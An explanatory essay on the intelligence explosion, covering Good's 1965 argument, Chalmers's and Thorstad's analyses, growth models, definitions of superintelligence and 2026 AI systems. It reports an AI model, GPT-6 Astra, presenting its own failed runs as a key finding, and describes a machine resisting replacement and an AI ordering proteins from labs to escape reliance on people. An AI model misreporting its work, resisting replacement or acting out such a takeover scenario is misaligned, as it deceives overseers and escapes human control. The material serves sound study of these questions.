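# The Intelligence Explosion and Superintelligence: Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Economics of Self-Improving AI

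## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could build a successor better than itself. The successor could do the same, and after enough rounds machines would be far more intelligent than people. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, named the idea in 1965. Philosophers and economists have since taken it up, and AI companies now talk openly about having their systems design the next ones.

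### From Good to the economists

Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion some years before he used the phrase. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He expected it to be abrupt because no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared some critical size, so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. The better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) set out the argument in a few sentences, using "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would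 build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He used "Singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and old ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought such intelligence could come from AI, but also from computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

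Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed by default that a single "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. In late 2008 he defended a rapid explosion in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower growth, with the gains spread over many firms and inventions. The institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is their slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

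The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the argument as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Yudkowsky returned to it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examined how quickly machines might go from roughly human ability to an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain of interest.

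Many economists began studying the intelligence explosion after 2017, when Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate without limit. Economists already had a theory of how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth, and replacing the human researchers in it with AI systems was a natural step. Much of the recent work builds on the 2017 analysis, including two papers from the late summer of 2026 that supply most of the definitions below.

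Expert opinion has moved too. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample is small, "could" is a weak word, and the answers depend heavily on what the experts took the words to mean.

### Four notions that people confuse

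In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that they say writers conflate under the name "recursive self-improvement". These distinctions are worth learning before any of the arguments.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Some writers use the phrase only when AI does all of this work. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also counts cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices (the main arithmetic inside neural networks) and now writes code for new AI systems.

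None of that has to lead to dramatic change. For example, if a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, runs at half the speed the chip allows, an AI system that rewrites it can at most double its speed. The next AI model then takes less time to train, which is a real case of AI improving AI, but once the kernel reaches the chip's limit, it can't be made any faster. Progress speeds up once and then returns to its old pace.

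Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all of the research work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from automatability, which requires only that AI could do the work as well as people at equal cost, since a company might keep employing researchers out of habit or because the law required it. Full automation would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, as simple arithmetic shows.

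Suppose a company hands all its research to AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips. They take a year to double the efficiency of the company's software, which lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, the doubled workforce needs two years for the second doubling. The third takes four years and the fourth takes eight. Progress slows down even though AI does all the research. If each doubling took only twice as much research as the last, the larger workforce would exactly offset the extra work, and every doubling would take a year. Progress would speed up only if the research required grew by less than a factor of two each time.

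That last kind of speedup is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Those inputs have been growing quickly. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Rapid progress is to be expected under those conditions, and it doesn't show how fast AI would improve if companies stopped hiring and adding chips. Acceleration could also end after it starts. AI might be very good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at others, and progress would then speed up only until the less improved parts held it back.

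The term "intelligence explosion" is usually used in Good's sense, to mean that machine intelligence runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower mathematical definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. A system that accelerated, became a thousand times more capable than any person and then levelled off would meet Good's definition but not theirs. Acceleration could also happen without an explosion in Good's sense, since AI progress might speed up for a while and reach a limit before AI got much past the human level.

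### What makes AI better

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting billions of numbers until the network does well on many examples. Better systems come from more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and more or better data. An intelligence explosion would have to come from improving one or more of these.

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a finished model. Experimental compute tests ideas beforehand, and includes many training runs whose results customers never see. Inference compute runs finished models, whether to answer customers or to do research. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI in 2024 used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments. Inference compute limits how many AI researchers a company can run at once, and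 experimental compute limits how many of their ideas they can test. Even a million AI researchers might make little progress if they had to share the same chips. No public source reveals how much inference compute the companies already devote to research.

Progress in algorithms lets developers do more with the same chips. It is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. For example, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a gain of roughly 2.5-fold every year. This yardstick is crude, because it tracks how efficiently developers can match an old model, and some methods help large models more than small ones. It does show why theorists of the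 explosion care so much about software, since a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already has, while more chips require factories and power stations.

Data is the hardest of these inputs to measure. It includes text, images, and problems with checkable answers that a model can practise on. A shortage of good data could limit AI progress however many chips and good algorithms developers had. Others reply that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, so the shortage would start to limit progress later than one might think.

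### Elasticity and the shapes of growth

Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the pace of algorithmic progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to experimental compute, then 1 per cent more compute makes progress about 0.5 per cent faster, and doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

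Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the level already reached. Suppose AI software becomes 1 per cent better. If yearly gains then become more than 1 per cent larger, the elasticity is above one and the percentage growth rate rises, because the gains are growing faster than the level they add to. If yearly gains become less than 1 per cent larger, the elasticity is below one and the growth rate falls.

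A single equation brings out how much difference that makes:

dx/dt = 0.1·x^a

Here x is the level of some capability, starting at 1, and t is time in years. The left side is the rate at which x rises, and the exponent a is the elasticity of that rate with respect to x. Growth starts at 10 per cent a year for any value of a.

| Exponent a | x after 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
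|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

With a = 1 growth is exponential: x doubles every 6.9 years for ever. With a = 0.5 each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and growth tails off in percentage terms although x never stops rising. With a = 1.5 each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as its predecessor. The first takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1, the next 2.9, and so on, and the whole endless series of doublings adds up to exactly 20 years. A date of this kind, at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite, is a finite-time singularity. (Vinge's Singularity is a different matter, a limit on what people can foresee.)

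Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, gave a simplified example in 1985. Suppose AIs took over the work of making computers faster, and ran on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, so that speed would become infinite after four years. The example leaves out the rising difficulty of research, which was enough to reverse the result for the automated company above.

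After ten years, the three rows of the table differ by less than a factor of two. Since nobody can measure machine intelligence precisely, someone living through those years might well not know which row they were in. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because, in this equation, any departure from a = 1, however small, eventually leads to either a slowdown or a singularity. Yudkowsky (2008), *Recursive Self-Improvement*, made this point informally in the debate with Hanson, arguing that a process that can improve other processes should either flatline or go "foom" when someone turns it on itself, and that steady progress on a human scale was the least likely result.

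That dichotomy is partly a product of the equation. Growth is super-exponential whenever the growth rate keeps rising without limit, and Ord shows that this does not always lead to a singularity. If the speed of improvement is proportional to x·log(x), for instance, x eventually exceeds every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. In his simpler example, a capability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on is growing super-exponentially but never reaches a singularity. So even a well-measured rise in the growth rate would not establish that a model with a singularity was the right one.

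Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. He takes the usual view to be that the equations hold for a while and fail before the date at which they predict one. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or the available hardware and data may impose a lower one. Each round of improvement also takes time, and AI developers seem very unlikely to reduce that time to zero. An explosion in Good's sense is still possible within these limits, because it requires only enough room for improvement above the human level. Some of the dangers do not depend on the shape of progress. If AI only made research ten times faster, with that shape unchanged, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of advances.

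## Good's argument of 1965, premise by premise

Good's argument fills one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of about fifty pages that deals mostly with how a brain or a machine might store and recall meanings. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he hoped to explain part of its behaviour by adapting the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, in which brain cells that fire together come to act as a unit. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

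### What Good claimed, and why he wanted the machine

Good opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat interprets Good's opening claim to mean that only better thinking could rescue people from problems like war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and that this thinking would have to come from machines.

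Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition. The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had a way to control it. Vinge later objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

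The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build that machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good (1962) had reasoned in much the same way three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He took the main problem to be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a small percentage more would pay for a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

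In the same chapter, Good expected monthly "giant strides" in medicine and other pressing fields. The machines could also give useful political and economic advice. They would need to, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. He explained in a note that by an "explosive" development in science he meant progress far faster than any previous scientific progress, which is a much weaker claim than runaway growth.

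In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that one was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society unimaginably. Both dates passed without such a machine. The missed dates suggest that the work was easy to underestimate, but they do not affect his argument, which is about what would happen once the machine existed.

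Late in life Good became much gloomier. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, a copy of which Barrat obtained from Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion. The passage Barrat quotes supports a narrower change, because Good still expected the machines to take over but no longer expected this to save anyone. The fear was not wholly new to him, since he had named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome in his 1958 IBM lecture.

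### Four premises

In the famous paragraph Good gave the definition and the first step, and left the reader to supply the rest. Suppose that somebody does build an ultraintelligent machine. To get from there to an explosion, one needs four premises:

1. Designing machines is one intellectual skill among others, so a machine that beats people at all of them also beats people at design.
2. A better designer can build a machine more intelligent than itself.
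3. The new machine can and will repeat the step, and so will its successors.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.

The claim that designing machines is one skill among others follows almost automatically from Good's definition, but that definition sets a very high bar for the first machine. In practice, a machine that beat people only at designing AI would start the process just as well. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, goes further and argues that the process could in principle begin with a system far below the human level if it could improve itself, though he doubts that such systems are easy to find.

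Chalmers fills in the reasoning for the claim that a designer can outdo itself. Suppose people build a machine, M, that is better at design than they are. M can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. People designed M, so M is no better than that best machine, and M can therefore design something better than itself. This successor is a better designer than M, so it can outdo anything M could have produced, including the successor itself.

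This argument assumes that there is always something better to build. If the best human design were already as good as any machine could be, M's superior skill would only let it reach the same design sooner. The premise therefore depends on the room left for improvement as well as on M's skill. Good had considered such a ceiling in 1962 and thought it unlikely. If machines did have one, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. He also considered whether a brain above a certain size would become unmanageable, as a company can, which would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred the explanation that the human head is about as large as it can get without making people top-heavy. If that is right, we can infer little from our own intelligence about how intelligent a machine could become.

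Whether a machine repeats the step depends partly on its motives. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Repetition also depends on whether the machine has the time and materials that each round takes.

The claim about shrinking gains is almost entirely about how difficult the problem is, which Good's definition does not address. A machine could be as clever and eager as he imagined, and the next improvement could still be very hard to find.

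### What happens if the gains shrink

The reasoning about M shows that each machine is more intelligent than the one before it, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and its successor is 10 per cent better. The table shows three cases. In the first, the gain is 10 per cent in every round. In the second, it is 10 per cent divided by the number of the round: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. In the third, each gain is half the one before: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on.

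| Gain in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 1.61 | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |
| 10 per cent divided by the round number | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With halving gains, every machine is better than its designer, yet none gets more than about 21 per cent above the start. All of the premises hold except the one about shrinking gains, and there is no explosion. The middle row shows why that last premise should not be stated too weakly. The series there grows without limit, but it takes about six billion rounds to reach ten times the starting level.

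The length of each round also matters. Fifty rounds of 10 per cent improvement would be an explosion if each took a week, but if each took a decade, people would have five centuries to adapt.

### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step was false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++ soon after. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. These limits are deliberately loose, much looser than those of Vinge or the young Yudkowsky.

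Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters (such as nuclear war), disinclination, and active prevention, as when people forbid the research because they decide an intelligence explosion would be bad. He sorts defeaters into failures of motivation and unfavourable circumstances. He does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that it will happen unless something prevents it.

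The border between a defeater and a false premise is still blurry, as he admits. A shortage of resources could count as a defeater, which leaves the premises intact, or it could mean that the machine never had the capacity to build a successor, which makes that premise false. The choice of label doesn't affect whether an explosion will happen.

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it a better brain. With machine learning,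 developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and today's leading AI systems are built this way.

The last step, from AI+ to AI++, restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. AI1 is the first AI+ system, AI0 is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIn can create a system AIn+1 that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers notes that repeatedly adding a fixed amount might not produce a meaningful increase, so he suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as some multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. If δ is 10 per cent, 49 rounds are enough.

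The argument now depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He names three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, as in his example of gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Or greater intelligence may not make a system a better designer. To make the thesis easier to defend, he confines it to one suitable type of system, one value of δ, and a limited number of rounds, perhaps a hundred. A proponent therefore need only believe that the gains hold up until machines are far more intelligent than humans.

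Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need the word "intelligence", which some psychologists think does not refer to a single thing. The argument can instead use any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, programming ability explodes. Other abilities would explode too, but only if they increase with programming ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would do so than that the ability to be happy would.

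### Thorstad's objections, and what one can say back

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level. But he rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will get better at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

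Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed to Alan Turing, whose design ability was supposedly only a little greater than the average person's, but who helped invent the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that large returns would continue over a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. If the example is about design ability alone, it requires that Turing's machines had some design ability of their own, which is doubtful, and that Turing's advantage over other people was small,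 which his achievements give no reason to think.

These criticisms leave the proportionality thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false. A single example could hardly establish a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

Thorstad also thinks the hypothesis is implausible enough at the outset to require exceptionally strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

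That is a fair warning against extending a curve, but some of the implausibility comes from how much speed Thorstad builds into the hypothesis. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he gives this as a reason why most authors assume faster-than-exponential growth. But twenty years is well inside Chalmers's "within decades", so a person could accept everything Thorstad says against faster-than-exponential growth and still think Chalmers's conclusion was true. Thorstad would resist that, since he regards even sustained exponential growth as a very strong assumption, but it is a weaker one than the faster-than-exponential growth he spends most effort making look implausible.

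He also objects that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power went with only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which few people would claim.

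Whether growth in ability looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. The Elo scale used in chess is logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, and steady growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that an argument which succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. This weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but it doesn't help proponents of an intelligence explosion either. Until somebody defines 10 per cent more intelligence, nobody can check whether it yields 10 per cent more design ability, and Thorstad is right that the people who make the claim should supply the definition.

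He then turns to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but can't speed up the remaining tenth at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical steps such as mining materials, building chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and supplying energy may be hard to speed up. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them, so intelligence could grow far beyond ours even if growth eventually stops.

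The objection about delay is harder to answer, because chip factories won't suddenly be built thousands of times faster. Better software avoids that delay, but Thorstad suspects that software may also be close to its limits, given how long people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700 since 2019, so the methods in use then were probably not close to their limits, though this can't show how much room for improvement is left now.

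The remaining objection bears most directly on shrinking gains. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In computer chips, a given amount of research produced one-eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971.

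Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape this, because the growing difficulty of finding good ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents". The associate editor of the book containing Good's 1962 chapter made a similar point in a note at the end of the chapter, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

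One can accept all of that and still expect an explosion. Thorstad explains in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a *fixed* amount of research produces, but in Good's argument the amount of research grows. While the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies kept adding researchers and money from outside the process. If AI systems do the research, each improvement itself adds to the research force, either because the new systems are better researchers or because more of them fit on the same chips.

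Thorstad argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but the research workforce compounds too. In the automated company from the start of this subject, the AI workforce doubles whenever its software becomes twice as efficient. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, then after ten doublings the work is about 58 times harder, but the workforce is 1,024 times larger, so progress is nearly 18 times faster than at the start. If each doubling requires three times as much research, the work is about 59,000 times harder after ten doublings, and progress is 58 times slower than at the start. Good ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad mentions that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, whom he counts among those who have argued for the hypothesis, build falling research productivity into their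 models. He presents this as a concession, but it also means that falling productivity alone cannot settle the question. The answer depends on how fast productivity falls, which economists have tried to estimate for AI research.

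## What counts as superintelligence

Good's argument ends with machines far beyond the human level, and judging whether that has happened requires a definition of "far beyond". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that is greatly better than people at thinking, in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of, how it works and whether it is conscious. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain.

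Good's ultraintelligent machine has to be broader still. His definition covers every intellectual activity, so a single weakness would disqualify a machine. AGI is a lower standard, because it only has to do the cognitive tasks that people can do.

Good also compared his machine with individuals. Designing a modern AI chip or building a leading AI model takes hundreds or thousands of people. A machine could therefore be ultraintelligent in Good's sense and still be worse than a large company at designing its own successor, unless its owners could afford to run many copies of it.

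### Intelligence without a human yardstick

In 2013 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and built the phrase up in three steps.

1. Optimization is steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered games towards wins while Kasparov tried to steer them elsewhere. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did, but they could predict that it would win.
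2. Cross-domain optimization works on many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could only play chess.
3. Efficient optimization gets its results quickly and with little computation. Natural selection also solves problems in many domains, but it is far slower and more wasteful than a human engineer.

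On this account, a more intelligent system hits a smaller target among the possibilities, with less computation and in more domains.

| Term | Compared with | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | People | All cognitive tasks | At least equal |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
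| Efficient cross-domain optimization (Yudkowsky) | Nothing in particular | A matter of degree | A matter of degree |

Yudkowsky doubted that his definition was much use for studying an intelligence explosion, because the historical record rarely shows how small a target a mind can hit. For that purpose he was content with "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which lets people play chess, price bonds and work out gravity. He noted that early scientists who wondered why fire is hot could just point at a fire. If they had defined it as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists later found did not exist, their question would have assumed a false theory.

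A definition of self-improvement can also inadvertently make an intelligence explosion seem impossible. Yudkowsky criticized a definition under which an isolated program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of its shortest possible description, increases. Mathematicians can prove that this happens extremely slowly. But an AI could rewrite its own code and invent powerful technologies without improving in that sense, so the proof does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

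### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, running on fast hardware. He estimated that at ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

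A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing group across many general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times the Earth's population and the same communication technology. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there. Collective superintelligences do best on problems that can be split into parts.

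AI companies already run large teams of AI agents on such problems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, working around the clock for eight days, to build a prototype operating system. The system started up on a laptop and had windows, a login screen and its own disk drivers. The teamwork is impressive, but human companies have built much better operating systems, so the result is nowhere near Bostrom's standard.

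A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The natural comparison is the gap between people and other animals. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever reach a human insight. Bostrom pointed out that some people of normal intelligence cannot recognize faces or follow a tune, which suggests that ordinary minds depend on specialized talents. There may be other talents that no human has, and we would have little idea what they were.

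Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually create the other two by doing the necessary research. Until then, a quality superintelligence might solve problems that fast or numerous human-like minds could not.

### How much room the brain leaves

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the circuits on a modern chip switch billions of times a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about two million times faster. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. If any two parts of a mind must exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a mind made of nerves can be only half a metre across, while one wired with optical cable could be 1,000 kilometres across. A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither constraint.

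A chip that switches ten million times faster than a neuron would not think ten million times faster, because the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once and a chip simulating them would have to process many of them in turn. The figures also have little bearing on the quality of thought, as Vinge's dog suggests. But they make it hard to believe that the human brain is about as capable as a physical object can be.

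In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that it is physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times faster than ours without making it smaller or colder. A human mind running at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours.

Such a mind would still have to wait for almost everything outside itself. If a person took one second to answer a question, the wait would seem to the mind like eleven and a half days. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that make short proteins to order within 72 hours, which would seem like more than 8,000 years. Ordinary computers would be no faster than they are now, so a program that runs for an hour would seem to take 114 years, and training a new AI model for three months would seem to take 250,000 years.

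How much the speed-up helps therefore depends on the subject. A mathematician could do centuries of work overnight, since mathematics needs little besides thought, while a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. AI research lies somewhere between because its experiments need time on chips, although a mind that could think for centuries between experiments would presumably choose them very well.

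Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would look for faster tools. In his illustration of an intelligence explosion, an AI designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory, and uses the products to build molecular machinery that can make things much faster than people can. After a few days, it no longer needs people to make things for it. The scenario's weak point is that the AI would have to get an entirely new technology right in very few attempts, and nobody knows how far thought can replace experiment in that kind of work.

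### Routes to superintelligence

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological improvement (such as selecting embryos for intelligence), brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He thought that having several routes made success more likely, and he expected AI to succeed first. Emulation needs scanning technology that does not exist. Selected embryos take about twenty years to grow up, and biology limits how far they could go. Implants are risky and would add little for healthy people, who already take in information through their eyes faster than they can make sense of it. Organizations improve only gradually. AI does not have to imitate the brain, and once it exists its owners can copy and edit it, which they can't do with a person. Yudkowsky adds that brains are full of "undocumented spaghetti code" and that even reading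 them, let alone editing them, takes great medical ingenuity.

### The systems of late 2026

AI systems are now better than any human at some intellectual work. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof's code in Lean, a proof-checking program, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On the day the model was released, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived.

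The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own employees' work, and marks the results as it would a colleague's. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

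A careful beginner might have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

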